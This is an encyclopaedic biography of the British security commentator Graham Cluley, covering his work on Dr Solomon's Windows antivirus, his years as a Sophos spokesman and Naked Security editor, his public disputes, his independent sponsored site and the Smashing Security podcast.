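# Graham Cluley: a career from antivirus programmer to independent security commentator and podcaster

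## From computer games to Dr Solomon's antivirus software

Graham Cluley (born 1969) is a British computer security commentator. He runs a security news site under his own name, gives talks to companies and conferences, and presents Smashing Security, a weekly podcast. He began as a programmer, and in 1992 he wrote the first Windows version of Dr Solomon's Anti-Virus Toolkit, a British antivirus product. Over the following years he moved from writing the software to explaining it. Most accounts of that period are Cluley's own, given long afterwards, though a few magazines from 1992 can be used to check them.

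### Viruses and scanners around 1990

A computer virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs or disks. Malware is the wider term for any software written to do harm. Around 1990 most PCs had no network connection, so viruses spread on floppy disks. Many infected the boot sector, the small area of a disk that a PC reads first when it starts. If someone switched on a PC with an infected floppy in the drive, the PC ran the virus. By the time the screen showed a message about a "non-system disk", the virus had copied itself to the hard disk, from which it could infect the next floppy. In the *Interview Special* episode of Malicious Life, a podcast on the history of computer crime, Cluley recalled that a virus took months to get around the world this way, if it ever did. Viruses spread faster on magazine cover disks, because copies of one infected master disk could reach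 every reader.

Few people had seen a virus, and some doubted that any existed. Peter Norton, whose name was on a popular set of PC utilities, told an interviewer in 1988 that viruses were an urban legend, like the crocodiles in the New York sewers. *1988 The Game Begins*, part of a history supplied by Dr Solomon's Software, includes this story and mentions a British expert who claimed to have proof that viruses were imaginary. Cluley likes to add that an antivirus product with Norton's name on it followed. He puts the gap at about 18 months in the podcast and at "a few years" in A-Speakers' *Interview with Graham Cluley* (2017). The sceptics were wrong, but they had a point about how rare most viruses were. In October 1992 Virus Bulletin (1992), a British journal for the antivirus trade, put the number of known viruses at well over 1,500, of which fewer than a hundred normally turned up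 outside research laboratories.

Antivirus programs looked for viruses mainly by signature, a string of bytes typical of one known virus. Programmers write bytes in hexadecimal, two characters to a byte, and the November issue of Virus Bulletin (1992) printed a 24-byte signature for a virus called WinVir14. It begins A1 40 01 E8. Suppose a scanner has only those four bytes to go on and opens a file containing this:

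3C A1 07 A1 40 01 E8 72

The scanner compares the signature with the file, starting at the first byte. That byte is 3C, not A1, so the scanner moves to the second byte. This one matches, but the third is 07 where the signature has 40. Starting from the fourth byte, all four bytes match, and the scanner reports the virus. A longer signature lowers the risk that a harmless program happens to contain the same sequence.

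The method depends on every copy of the virus containing the same bytes. Suppose the virus adds 1 to each byte of its main code before saving a copy, and includes a short routine that subtracts 1 when the copy runs. A1 40 01 E8 becomes A2 41 02 E9 on the disk. The next copy adds 2, giving A3 42 03 EA. The virus behaves as before, but the scanner no longer finds it. The scanner can search for the unscrambling routine instead, since that part has to stay readable, but a virus writer can vary the routine too. Viruses that vary it are called polymorphic. One of them, Starship, changed both its key and its method of encryption with each infection, and the analyst who examined it for Virus Bulletin concluded that simple string matching could not identify it in files. He suggested using the tests that Starship ran to avoid infecting a file twice, but warned that they might also flag clean files.

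A Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger packaged the trick as the Mutation Engine, which others could build into their own viruses. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992), the researcher Joe Wells found that a scanner could catch these viruses by looking for the engine. Alan Solomon, who founded the Toolkit's maker, S&S International, had also cracked it. He said the engine was no threat but called polymorphic viruses in general "a major pain". Elsewhere, Solomon maintained that nobody could write a virus that scanners would miss. Virus Bulletin replied that a scanner could detect any virus if it flagged every file as infected.

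Each new virus also required a new signature. Cluley told Malicious Life that about 200 new viruses appeared each month when he started, and that S&S posted updates on floppy disk, every three months to most customers and never more than monthly. In late 1992 the Windows Toolkit cost £125 with quarterly updates and £220 with monthly ones. In a serious outbreak, staff could read a signature over the telephone for the customer to type in. The figure of 200 may come from a slightly later year, because the Toolkit's built-in encyclopaedia covered only 1,220 viruses and 940 variants in November 1992. At 200 a month, that total would have been reached in eleven months, but viruses had been circulating since the 1980s.

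### The shareware games and the job offer

Cluley had no background in security when he entered this business. He had written games, starting as a boy on a Sinclair ZX81, a home computer with 1 KB of memory. He told the story in April 1992 in Red Herring, a magazine for adventure game players. At school he wrote a multi-player adventure for the classroom network. He failed his A levels and then took a computing course at Guildford College of Technology. There he used the college's Prime minicomputer to write a text adventure, a game played by typing commands and reading the replies. Its main character was a troll based on an accounts lecturer called Derek. After another lecturer objected, the character became Alan the Gribbley and the game became *Jacaranda Jim*.

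With help from a fellow student, Alex Bull, Cluley moved *Jacaranda Jim* to the PC and sent it to every shareware distributor he could find. Shareware is software given away with a request that users who like it send the author money. *Humbug*, a larger and harder text adventure, took him about a year and, according to IFWiki's *Graham Cluley*, was first released with the February 1991 issue of the magazine *PC Plus*. He also wrote two arcade games more quickly: *Blox*, a copy of *Tetris* that he finished in one night, and *Wibbling Wilf*, a maze game like *Pac-Man*. People who paid for the adventures received hints and maps. Adventureland's *Humbug Software/Graham Cluley* reports more than 2,000 paid registrations by April 1994, at £6 for *Jacaranda Jim* and £9 for *Humbug*. Cluley made both adventures free in 1997.

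Each game also checked its own file for changes and would not run if it found any. This would have exposed many common viruses, though not those that hid their changes.

Cluley was hired because of the message at the end of his games. As he told Malicious Life, it described him as an impoverished programmer who needed £5 or £10 to visit his girlfriend in Paris and buy her a trolley-load of cheesy biscuits. Solomon's two daughters liked the games, and one day Cluley came home from a temporary job to find a parcel on the doorstep. His 2009 article *My encounters with the greatest Britons in IT history* gives the fullest list of its contents: drawings of his characters, a cheque for £20, a packet of cheesy biscuits, a copy of the Toolkit, and a letter telling him to get in touch if he wanted a job.

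Other accounts differ, most obviously about the money. David Bisson, who interviewed Cluley for the security company Tripwire, mentions the £20 cheque, as does the podcast. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Interview*, a profile written after Cluley had left Sophos, the message asked for £10 and the interviewer remarks that "there was no £10", only biscuits. The natural reading is that no money came, although the remark is technically consistent with a £20 cheque. The earliest of these accounts, iTnews' *Me and my job* from 2005, does not mention a cheque either.

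More importantly, in the 2005 account the message in the games said "Please give me a job", and Solomon responded with biscuits and an interview. In the later accounts, Cluley asked only for money and the offer came unexpectedly. He was certainly looking for work, since he told Infosecurity Magazine about interviews at several software companies, one of which asked whether he would stop selling his games. If the 2005 wording is right, the offer was less accidental than he has since suggested. All five versions of the story come from Cluley. The biscuits appear in every version, and Solomon's children appear in three.

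He told Malicious Life that he started in "1991, I think, or 1992". The later end of that range looks more likely. In *Graham Cluley interviewed by Tripwire's David Bisson*, Cluley introduced an old interview with a games magazine by writing that in 1992 he had been the Windows Toolkit's chief programmer for only "a few months", so he could not have started much before the autumn of 1991. The *About* page of his website now advertises more than 35 years' experience, which would be true only if he started in 1991.

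### Writing the Windows Toolkit

The Toolkit was more than two years old when Cluley arrived. At the end of 1988, a virus called Jerusalem had tied up dozens of people at a large financial institution for several days. S&S concluded that such customers could clean up by themselves if they had a decent detector, and wrote one. Some short biographies therefore overstate Cluley's role. *Graham Cluley*, a profile published by the security training organisation SANS, states that he "wrote Dr Solomon's Anti-Virus Toolkit". On his own website, Cluley claims only to have written the first version for Windows, and the evidence supports this.

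By Cluley's account of the division of labour, he joined as "chief Windows programmer" and was the only Windows programmer, while a colleague named Neil wrote the version for DOS, the text-based system on which Windows then ran. Solomon concentrated on the version for OS/2, a rival operating system from IBM, and on the hardest parts of the detection work: the engine that found viruses, and disassembly, which means taking a virus's code apart to see what it does.

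Keith Jackson reviewed Cluley's finished Windows program for Virus Bulletin in November 1992. It had menus and buttons for scanning disks, repairing infected files and browsing the virus encyclopaedia. It could also take checksums, numbers calculated from a file's contents that reveal any later change to it. A scheduler ran scans and checksums in the background, which Jackson counted among the biggest advantages of the Windows version. The program still worked after he deleted the DOS scanner from his hard disk, so Cluley had built more than a set of buttons for launching the old software. The Windows version checked Jackson's disk in 19.8 seconds, compared with 18.1 for the DOS version, whereas most Windows scanners he had seen were significantly slower than their DOS equivalents.

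Users still needed DOS to inspect memory or repair a damaged disk partition. The scheduler read 1532, typed without a colon, as 15:02, and one type of file check crashed every half dozen runs. Jackson called these quibbles and could find "no real fault" with the implementation, but he gave "a firm no" to the question of whether anybody needed a Windows antivirus program.

Virus Bulletin had explained the reasoning a month earlier, in its editorial on the product's launch. Before a Windows scanner can run, the PC has to start from its hard disk, load its device drivers and then load Windows. A virus can get into memory at any of these stages and then interfere with the search, for instance by showing the scanner a clean copy of an infected file. The safe procedure was to start from a clean floppy and scan from DOS. Although Jan Hruska of Sophos, which sold a competing scanner, sat on the journal's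 advisory board, the editorial applied the objection to every Windows antivirus package, and Solomon conceded the point at the launch. The editor also described the Toolkit as a product of doubtful necessity that would sell anyway, like inflatable bananas and plastic bosoms, and Cluley has enjoyed quoting the comparison ever since.

The critics were right on security grounds, but they judged the program against a routine that a careful technician would follow and many ordinary users would not. Jackson acknowledged that the Toolkit would have achieved something if it got people to run automatic checks. The same November issue carried the analysis of WinVir14, the first virus written to infect Windows programs.

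### From programmer to presenter

Cluley dates his change of direction to a network show in Birmingham in 1992. He told Infosecurity Magazine that he went to see the program launched, watched the sales staff demonstrate "all the wrong stuff", and took over. People told him he was good at it. Virus Bulletin places the launch on 15 September at an exhibition called Business Computing '92 and does not name the city, so Cluley may be describing that event loosely or remembering another show from the same year.

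Cluley gradually became a spokesman, continuing to program for some time, starting to give talks, and then working in product management and marketing. He explains that the marketing staff could communicate but did not understand malware, while the laboratory staff understood it but struggled on stage, and he was passable at both. He says the programmers hated him for it. In 2005 he named Solomon as an influence for the way Solomon described complicated security problems to people who did not know the jargon.

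Cluley also had a stage act, described in an interview titled *Malware Party Tricks and Cybersecurity Trends* (Mattingly, 2021), in which the audience shouted out the name of any virus and he told them from memory what it did. Frodo added 4,096 bytes to a file and displayed the words "Frodo lives". Stoned displayed a message saying that the PC was stoned one in every eight times it started. He had learned the details from virus encyclopaedias, and the act worked because there were few enough viruses to memorise and many of them did something visible. He had less to recite as viruses multiplied and criminals began writing malware that stayed hidden to make money.

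In 1998 the American company McAfee, then trading as Network Associates, bought Dr Solomon's Software, as S&S had become. Cluley left about six weeks after the takeover. He told Infosecurity Magazine that he lacked confidence in the management and was no longer having fun. His website biography lists "senior roles" at McAfee and Sophos, and the SANS profile uses similar wording, but he spent only weeks at McAfee and well over a decade at Sophos. His estimates of his time at Dr Solomon's also vary, from "six or seven years" in the magazine to "eight or nine" in his account to Bisson. He started in 1991 or 1992 and left in 1998, which fits the shorter estimate. He called his years at Dr Solomon's the happiest he had spent in the industry. After some time off, he joined Sophos in 1999, when it was still very small.

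## Public voice of Sophos and the Naked Security site, 1999 to 2013

Cluley was a senior technology consultant at Sophos, an antivirus company with its British headquarters in Oxford. He spent most of his time dealing with the media and, later, running the company's news site. He was also head of corporate communications.

### Between the virus laboratory and the press

Cluley described himself to Bisson as "the missing link between the firm's virus lab and the outside world". As at Dr Solomon's, he was valuable because he knew enough about both programming and marketing. He could follow the analysts' findings and explain to newspaper journalists what a new piece of malware did, who should worry and what they should do about it.

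Sophos wanted the publicity, and Cluley told Infosecurity Magazine that his work helped the company get more press coverage than its size would suggest. In *Congrats* (2009), published in Virus Bulletin, Helen Martin congratulated him on some blogging awards and credited him with "spreading the word of safe computing (and the name of Sophos)".

The shift from showy viruses to hidden malware gave Cluley more to explain. As he recalled in Malicious Life, programs that stole AOL customers' passwords became a serious problem in the late 1990s. Botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one person's control, followed in the early 2000s. Victims saw no sign of either, so they had to learn about them from someone else.

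A case from June 2010 shows how a Sophos finding reached the press. Donato Ferrante of SophosLabs, the company's research laboratory, reported on a blog that a hacked website was using an unpatched flaw in Windows XP to install a Trojan horse, malware that passes itself off as something harmless. Cluley then wrote his own post, giving Sophos's detection names for the web page and the Trojan, pointing readers to Microsoft's advice and attacking the Google researcher who had published the flaw. *Zero-day Microsoft flaw already being exploited*, published by iTnews the next day, gave one paragraph to the laboratory's discovery and three to Cluley's opinion of the researcher. The American journalist Brian Krebs also passed on Sophos's warning, in KrebsOnSecurity (2010), and urged readers to disable the vulnerable part of Windows.

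The public repeatedly asked Cluley whether antivirus companies wrote the viruses themselves. He would joke that he did, and that he had been on the grassy knoll when President Kennedy was shot, or ask why anyone would pay him to write viruses when so many teenagers did it for nothing. Virus writers sometimes introduced themselves to him by their pseudonyms at trade shows.

Being recognisable also made Cluley a target for impersonation. Someone used his photograph to open a fake Facebook account and posted about child abuse under his name. Angry readers complained to his employer's chief executive and personnel department, and some sent death threats. The company knew he was not responsible. By his account, Facebook told him to go to the police and acted only when he pointed out that his employer owned the copyright in the photograph.

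### From a laboratory blog to Naked Security

Cluley wrote his first blog post on 25 October 2007 for the SophosLabs blog, where malware researchers normally published technical notes. The post was about a plastic toy frog called Freddi Staur, an anagram of "ID fraudster". Cluley felt that a BBC programme had stolen a Sophos idea for showing the danger of accepting Facebook friend requests from strangers. He told the story around 2020 in *Goodbye Naked Security?*, the main account of how the company's blogging developed.

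The researchers tired of this sort of thing, "quite reasonably" in his view, and in April 2008 Sophos gave him a separate blog on its website, called "Graham Cluley's blog". The first post, on 23 April, wished Trojan horses a happy 3193rd birthday.

The new blog shared its servers with the rest of sophos.com. On a few occasions, a popular post drew enough visitors to overload those servers and take down the whole company website. The effect resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately floods a website with traffic. The IT department asked Cluley for a day's warning before he published a popular article, but he could not predict which articles would be popular.

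Sophos solved the problem by building a separate site on sturdier infrastructure. Naked Security opened on 28 October 2010 and offered security news in plain language. Cluley edited it and thinks he was its most prolific writer. His colleagues Carole Theriault, Paul Ducklin and Chet Wisniewski also wrote for it, and the journalist Lisa Vaas joined later.

The biography printed with the Infosecurity Magazine interview states that Cluley founded Naked Security, but in his own account he credits Theriault's "organisational wizardry and sheer energy" with getting the site built. In a comment under that account, Vaas addressed both of them as the people who had started it. They are more fairly described as joint founders, because Cluley's blog supplied the audience and the reason for a new site, and Theriault turned the blog into that site.

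Cluley says he wrote more than 2,500 articles for Naked Security before he left. The site's archive also held posts from his earlier blog, such as one from June 2009 about his game *Blox* going on display at Bletchley Park. Counting from April 2008, he averaged about 1.3 articles a day, including weekends, which is a lot for someone who also had a spokesman's duties. If he wrote them all after the site's launch, the average was about 2.6. A former colleague recalled that Sophos had translated more than 1,000 of the site's posts into French.

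*Goodbye Naked Security?* responded to a report in The Register, a technology news site, that Sophos might wind down Naked Security. Cluley's contacts told him the aim was to save money, and he called the move a "dumb idea". Naked Security had just won best corporate blog at the European Cybersecurity Blogger Awards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Blogger Awards Winners Announced*.

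The site continued for about three more years. Sophos eventually told readers that it had moved the articles to Sophos News, its main blog, and was redirecting the old addresses there. The notice refers to Twitter as X, so it dates from July 2023 or later. Sophos said it wanted to concentrate on original threat research for people who defend networks, a narrower readership than Cluley's.

### The quarrel with Gigabyte

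In the early 2000s Cluley had a long public quarrel with a Belgian virus writer who called herself Gigabyte. It began with his comments about the sex of virus writers. He told Malicious Life that she believed he had said girls were not clever enough to write viruses. He insists he meant that girls were too clever to bother and had better things to do than a "childish pointless activity" for men.

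He did not quote his original words, and her side of the argument comes mostly from his account. But she could reasonably have taken offence even at his version, which complimented women in general while dismissing what she did as childish, when she was one of very few women known to do it.

Gigabyte responded by writing viruses that mentioned Cluley, intended as demonstrations rather than for release. The best known, Coconut, displayed a picture of his head and invited the user to throw coconuts at it. Cluley believes that the more often the user hit the picture, the fewer files the virus infected. He would have preferred her not to write a virus, but he admitted this one was "quite witty".

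He also kept the quarrel going by suggesting to reporters who asked about her motives that she had a bit of a crush on him, which made her angrier. He has since said he was being "a little bit childish and silly". Journalists liked the story of a young blonde woman who wrote viruses and practised kickboxing, and one security company asked Cluley whether he would sing karaoke with her at its conference, though this never happened. The police eventually identified her, but she did not go to prison, and Cluley understood that she had become an IT technician. The two have exchanged a few messages on Twitter, though he does not remember an apology.

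### The argument with Tavis Ormandy

Tavis Ormandy, the Google researcher whom Cluley attacked in June 2010, had found a flaw in Windows XP's Help and Support Center. This program opened whenever someone followed a link beginning "hcp://". Any web page could contain such a link, so the program was supposed to open only help pages on an approved list. Ormandy discovered that malformed characters in the address could defeat this check. He also found a help page that would run commands hidden in its address. An attacker could combine the two to run programs on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website.

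Ormandy reported the flaw to Microsoft on Saturday 5 June, and Microsoft acknowledged his report the same day. On Thursday 10 June he published the details and working attack code on a public mailing list. This made the flaw a zero-day, meaning outsiders knew how to exploit it before a fix existed.

Cluley objected at once in *Did Google engineer act irresponsibly over Microsoft zero-day disclosure?*, arguing that five days was not a reasonable time to expect a fix and noting that people were questioning such conduct from a Google employee. After Sophos found the hacked website, he wrote an angrier post, *Tavis Ormandy*, in which he asked Ormandy whether he had put his vanity "ahead of others' safety". He wrote that Microsoft needed time to make sure a fix did not cause new problems, and that a responsible researcher would have shared the details only once a safe patch was ready.

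Ormandy had given his reasons in the original announcement, *Microsoft Windows Help Centre Handles Malformed Escape Sequences Incorrectly* (2010). Others had broken hcp links several times before, so he thought there was a significant possibility that attackers had already studied the program. He believed Microsoft would have ignored a report without a working attack. He also objected to secrecy because it prevented researchers from pooling their knowledge on complicated problems. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

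He offered readers two defences. One was to switch off hcp links, much as Microsoft recommended. The other was an unofficial repair program he had written, which Microsoft's *Help and Support Center vulnerability full-disclosure posting* (2010) described as ineffective and easy to bypass. This supported Cluley's point that a rushed fix may not work.

Cluley had predicted that criminals would use the published code, and within about a week they did. Sophos had seen little damage by then. Cluley updated his second post to say that the owners of the hacked site had cleaned it up and that Sophos had not found another. It was also impossible to tell from the attack whether criminals had known of the flaw before the code was published, as Ormandy suspected.

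Microsoft released its fix on 13 July, 38 days after Ormandy's report. Cluley called the day *Patch Tavis Day* and accused Ormandy of acting "petulantly". A week later Google's security team, which included Ormandy, published its position in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010). The team complained that some software companies used the word "responsible" to delay fixes, sometimes for years, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. It said researchers could set a much shorter deadline if there was evidence that attackers already knew of the flaw.

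By that standard, five days looks hard to defend. Microsoft finished well within the limit, and Ormandy had offered a plausible suspicion about attackers but no evidence. Cluley's rule that researchers must always wait for a patch also had a weakness, because a company that never produced one could keep its customers uninformed indefinitely. He did not say what should happen in that case.

Fourteen months later, Ormandy examined Sophos's own product and presented his findings at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Dark Reading's *Google Researcher Dissects Sophos Antivirus Software* (2011) reported his complaint that antivirus companies misled customers by describing their products falsely or inadequately. According to Silicon UK, he found that software had generated most of Sophos's signatures automatically, although the company claimed that people reviewed them. He also found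 that many signatures matched irrelevant data. Some encrypted files came with the key needed to unlock them, and one protective feature did not work on Windows Vista or later.

Cluley replied for Sophos, assuring customers that the findings did not compromise their protection. He said that the company used the criticised encryption in only a few cases and was phasing it out. He also promised to fix a weakness that might let an attacker send false signatures, though he thought such an attack unlikely. Ormandy announced his paper in *Sophos Antivirus Review* (2011), where he wrote that his impression of the technology was "not positive" but that Sophos had told him it was making changes in response, including "a real authentication scheme".

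In November 2012 Ormandy published a second, more serious set of findings. One flaw was in how the product read PDF files. Another could let a malicious website get into a user's accounts on other sites, including email and banking. He also accused Sophos of disabling a Windows defence that shuffles the positions of programs in memory so that attackers cannot predict them. Silicon UK quoted his advice to use Sophos products only on "low-value non-critical systems". He complained in iTnews' *Multiple critical flaws flagged in Sophos* that the company was ill-equipped to deal with even one co-operative researcher.

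This time Ormandy had agreed to hold back his findings for two months. Sophos defended its product on Naked Security. It said it had seen no attacks using the flaws, had fixed several of them and would start releasing more fixes on 28 November. It also thanked Ormandy for his "responsible approach", nearly the opposite of how Cluley had described him in 2010.

Silicon UK traced the bad feeling back to Cluley's posts, but Ormandy had said in 2011 that he chose Sophos simply because its software was readily available. The flaws were real whatever his motive, and Sophos patched them. The CERT Coordination Center's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) warned the public about them.

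### Awards and how the winners were chosen

Cluley won most of his awards in these years by popular vote. In November 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly named him Twitter user of the year and gave his blog the prizes for best IT security blog and best blog overall. Readers nominated candidates and then voted online. Cluley wrote in *Crikey! I'm a finalist in the Computer Weekly IT Blog awards* that there seemed to be no rule against voting twice, and he asked his supporters not to use botnets. He beat Stephen Fry and the BBC's technology correspondent Rory Cellan-Jones to the Twitter award. Cluley reported in *Crumbs! A great night at the Computer Weekly Blog awards* that Cellan-Jones joked afterwards about investigating whether a botnet had been involved.

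The Computer Weekly blog awards were a fairly small contest. One year they drew 12,500 votes, with 400 blogs on the long list, according to Rebel's Guide to PM, a blog that won the project management category. A candidate with a busy blog and many Twitter followers could ask for votes directly, and Cluley did. His appeal for the 2010 awards, *Graham Cluley a finalist in the Computer Weekly blog awards*, used the slogan "Vote Cluley, and impress my boss".

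Some biographies credit him with the Twitter award in both 2009 and 2010, but the second win is less certain. Sophos (2011) stated in a press release that Computer Weekly's readers had voted him security blogger of the year in both years, but it mentioned the Twitter title without a date. Sophos also announced that in February 2011 readers of SC Magazine, a security trade title, had voted Cluley best security blogger, and other security bloggers had chosen Naked Security as the most educational blog. KrebsOnSecurity (2011), which won a prize at the same bloggers' awards, confirms Naked Security's win.

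In 2009, the journalists Iain Thomson and Shaun Nichols listed the "Top 10 Great Britons in IT history". Alan Solomon came fifth, and Cluley received an honourable mention alongside the computer manufacturer Alan Sugar. A speaker's profile at Fortra, a security company, attributes the mention to Cluley's being "a leading authority in internet security". Cluley was more modest at the time, writing that he had not cracked Enigma or invented the web and that "all I really do is talk about computer security issues".

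Cluley joined the Infosecurity Europe Hall of Fame, which had more demanding criteria, in April 2011. Its inductees give talks at Infosecurity Europe, a trade show. Marc Jacob's *Infosecurity Europe 2011 Hall of Fame nominations now open* (2011) described two rounds of nominations and a vote by people in the industry. Candidates had to be internationally respected and to have made a clear, long-term contribution that advanced the field. Infosecurity Europe (2017) lists Neira Jones and Rik Ferguson, a blogger at the rival company Trend Micro, as fellow inductees from that year. Ferguson had also been runner-up to Cluley for Computer Weekly's security prize in 2009.

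### Leaving Sophos

Cluley and Theriault said goodbye to Naked Security's readers on 14 June 2013. Cluley has since attributed his departure mainly to boredom. He told Bisson that he bore Sophos no ill will, but that the work had become repetitive and he had thought, "If I don't go now, I'm going to die here!"

He told Infosecurity Magazine more bluntly that he had stayed too long and should have left about five years earlier, because the challenge had disappeared. That would have been 2008, the year he got his own blog, before Naked Security existed and before he won any of these awards. He also worried that people would remember him only as "the guy who used to work for Sophos".

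Cluley had no job to go to when he decided to leave Sophos. He called the decision impulsive, even reckless, and said he made it on a sunny day when he wanted to be in his garden. He knew he had enough of a reputation to find work if he needed it. Several security companies made him offers when they heard he was leaving, but he turned them down because he expected to be doing the same job at another company.

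## Working independently: grahamcluley.com and Smashing Security

Cluley began working for himself in the summer of 2013, writing on his own site, grahamcluley.com. One of the first things he did was go to the police. He told Malicious Life that he took along examples of what criminals had done to Brian Krebs, who investigates and names them. They had sent drugs to Krebs's home and brought an armed police team to his door. The police helped Cluley keep some of his personal details out of public company records. He thought he was a less likely target than Krebs because he mostly comments on crimes rather than unmasking the criminals.

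As an independent, Cluley works for many customers instead of one employer. Companies sponsor his site and podcast, commission articles and book him for talks, and some listeners pay for a subscription. He publishes the terms of several of these arrangements but not his earnings, so it is impossible to tell which brings in the most money.

### Selling a line at the top of the page

The site has one sponsor at a time. Under the terms in Graham Cluley Security News' *Sponsorship*, a company sponsors the site for a week, and a one-line message linking to the company's website runs at the top of every page. The company also supplies an article promoting its product or views, which Cluley sends to more than 17,000 newsletter subscribers and publishes permanently on the site at the end of the week. He also thanks the sponsor on LinkedIn, where he has about 30,000 followers.

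Most sites use advertising networks instead. In *I'm now offering sponsorship of this blog*, the Australian security blogger Troy Hunt explained why he wanted to stop using them. He had added one block of code to his pages, which loaded scripts from an advertising company, and those loaded more from a company he had never heard of. Such code can track readers or send them to another site, and many of his readers blocked it. Cluley's sponsors get an ordinary link with no outside code, which ad blockers don't block. Hunt copied the arrangement, noting that Cluley had already sold his space into 2017. It also let Hunt deal with sponsors directly and turn down those he disliked.

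Cluley also writes for several security companies, doing work much like what he did at Naked Security. We Live Security, the news site of the antivirus company ESET, credits him with 217 articles. The antivirus company Bitdefender published nine of his posts between 27 January and 3 March 2025. He has also written for Tripwire and Fortra. He lists these articles on his own site, with the company's web address beside each headline.

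They now make up most of what he lists there. Of the twelve items Cluley posted between 7 August and 2 September 2026, seven were for Bitdefender and two for Fortra. The other three announced podcast episodes.

Agencies differ widely on the price of his talks. AAE Speakers Bureau, an American agency, estimates $20,000 to $30,000 for a live event and $10,000 to $20,000 for an online one. In Britain, Speakers Corner lists him at £5,000 to £10,000, and Raise the Bar quotes £4,500 to £8,000 for a talk in the UK. AAE does not represent him, and its estimate may include transatlantic travel, so the British prices are probably a better guide to what he charges in Britain.

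### The attacks of November 2015

Working alone, Cluley also had to keep his site online without an IT department. On 3 November 2015, criminals launched a denial-of-service attack on ProtonMail, a Swiss encrypted email service, and demanded about $6,000 in bitcoin. The flood of traffic also disrupted ProtonMail's internet provider and hundreds of other companies. ProtonMail paid, saying that third parties had put it under a lot of pressure, but the attacks continued.

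In *ProtonMail gives in to DDoS blackmailers, pays $6000 ransom*, Cluley sympathised with the company but argued that paying would encourage more attacks. "My view is that there is always another way," he wrote on 6 November. The next day he reported that ProtonMail had promised never to pay again.

Cluley's own site came under attack on Sunday 8 November. He recounted in *I wrote about DDoS attacks, and my website got DDoS attacked* that he first thought the attackers might be after another customer of his hosting company. When he moved the site to an internet address that no other site used, the attack started again, so he knew he was the target.

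The traffic came from thousands of sources, and some of it was "reflected". In a reflection attack, the attacker sends requests to other people's machines with the victim's address forged as the sender, so the replies go to the victim. Cluley signed up for protection at 4.30 on Wednesday morning, a few hours before he was due to speak at a Microsoft conference.

Suspicion fell on the Armada Collective, a gang that was blackmailing several email services. IBTimes UK's *Armada Collective hackers target security expert for highlighting 'biggest ever DDoS attacks'* reported that the attack began after he wrote about the gang on 10 November. But by Cluley's own account, the attack had started two days before that article appeared, so the ProtonMail post fits the dates better.

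At the time, Cluley said he could not confirm who was responsible. Nobody had sent him a ransom demand, so he assumed the motive was personal. He later told Malicious Life that he suspected his advice not to pay had upset the attackers. Only the timing supports this. It was also unclear who had attacked ProtonMail, because the original blackmailers had written to the company to deny responsibility for the second attack.

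By then his view of paying had softened a little. He still disliked it, but could understand why a gambling site might pay to stay online before a big sporting event. A company that sells protection against these attacks had begun to defend his own site, a service he said he could not have afforded as "one man and his dog in his back bedroom".

### How independent is independent?

ESET describes Cluley on its site as an "independent security analyst", and in *About* he calls himself an independent keynote speaker. No security company employs him, and he can turn down work from any of them, but he does much of his business with the security industry.

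Cluley's home page lists fourteen engagements for 2025. At least eight were for companies that sell security or compliance products. Those eight were for seven companies, six of which (Akamai, Dashlane, KnowBe4, MetaCompliance, Qualys and Vanta) have also sponsored his podcast.

Having so many customers gives Cluley some independence. The podcast's list of past sponsors has more than 90 names, including six competing password managers, so he depends on none of them as he once depended on Sophos. Bitdefender may be an exception, given how many articles he writes for it. But nearly all the sponsors benefit when people worry about security and buy products, and having many of them does not remove that shared bias. Cluley once joked that his podcast mostly tells people not to reuse passwords, which is sound advice that a password manager company would also want him to give.

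Cluley is open about who sponsors his site. He labels the line at the top as a sponsor's message and publishes lists of past sponsors. The *Privacy policy* of his company, Cluley Associates, explains that the site uses sponsorship to avoid advertising code, and mentions the sponsored posts. In 2015 Cluley put "[Sponsor]" in the headlines of those posts. By 2023 he had dropped the word from the headlines, though he still filed the posts under the category "Sponsor". One of that year's sponsored headlines, "Automation is key to effective and efficient pentest reporting", reads like ordinary news.

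On his *Contact* page, Graham Cluley promises to address factual errors and warns that he will ignore anonymous complaints. Neither policy covers how he handles stories about sponsors.

In December 2026 the site's sponsor was Proton VPN, which comes from the company behind ProtonMail. Proton's advertisement now runs above a 2015 article in which Cluley accused ProtonMail of letting down "every company on the internet". He evidently does not delete criticism to please a sponsor. But he wrote the article long before this sponsorship, so it does not show whether he would be as blunt about a current sponsor.

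### Smashing Security

Cluley launched Smashing Security in December 2016 with his former Sophos colleague Carole Theriault and Vanja Svajcer. Later descriptions often leave Svajcer out, but Theriault named all three founders when she and Cluley looked back in *Smashing Security podcast #428*.

They recorded the first episode, about the difficulty of giving technical support to family and friends, as a video call. Cluley had thought that video wouldn't need editing. Theriault was petrified and recalled spending about ten hours writing her story. They soon switched to audio and learned to edit.

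Svajcer stopped being a regular host after ten episodes, and the other two began inviting a guest each week. Paul Ducklin, who had written for Naked Security, was an early guest. Maria Varmazis appeared most often, in 43 episodes by July 2025. Others included the journalist Geoff White, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and Rory Cellan-Jones, whom Cluley had beaten to the Twitter award in 2009.

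Each person brings one story from the week's security news and tells it to the others, who interrupt with questions and jokes. In the July 2025 episode, Cluley described Tea, a dating safety app on which women warned each other about men. He explained why a million women had joined in about a week, then revealed that the app had exposed some 72,000 images, including selfies and identity documents. Theriault asked why app stores did not suspend an app in that state. After the stories, everyone recommends something, preferably unrelated to security, in a segment called "Pick of the Week". An episode lasts about 45 minutes.

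The format depends on new stories. Theriault once researched, wrote and recorded a story before one of them noticed that it was three years old. She had to start again with another story, but she believed they still kept to the schedule.

The presenters of Smashing Security will read a sponsor's script, but the podcast encourages sponsors to let them improvise. It also offers sponsors 15-minute interviews within the show. *Smashing Security podcast #490* (Cluley, 2026) included both a sketch and an interview for 360 Privacy, a company concerned with the personal information available about executives. In the sketch, a man in a balaclava took less than ten seconds to find Cluley's home address online. In the interview, Chuck Randolph of 360 Privacy discussed the danger that such information creates. Cluley told listeners that the company was a sponsor, but the episode's written summary lists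 the interview alongside the news stories without mentioning the sponsorship.

Listeners can pay to avoid the advertisements. The show has supporters on Patreon, a website for regular donations. Cluley and Theriault also offered early, ad-free episodes of *Smashing Security* on Apple's podcast service for £4.99 a month or £39.99 a year.

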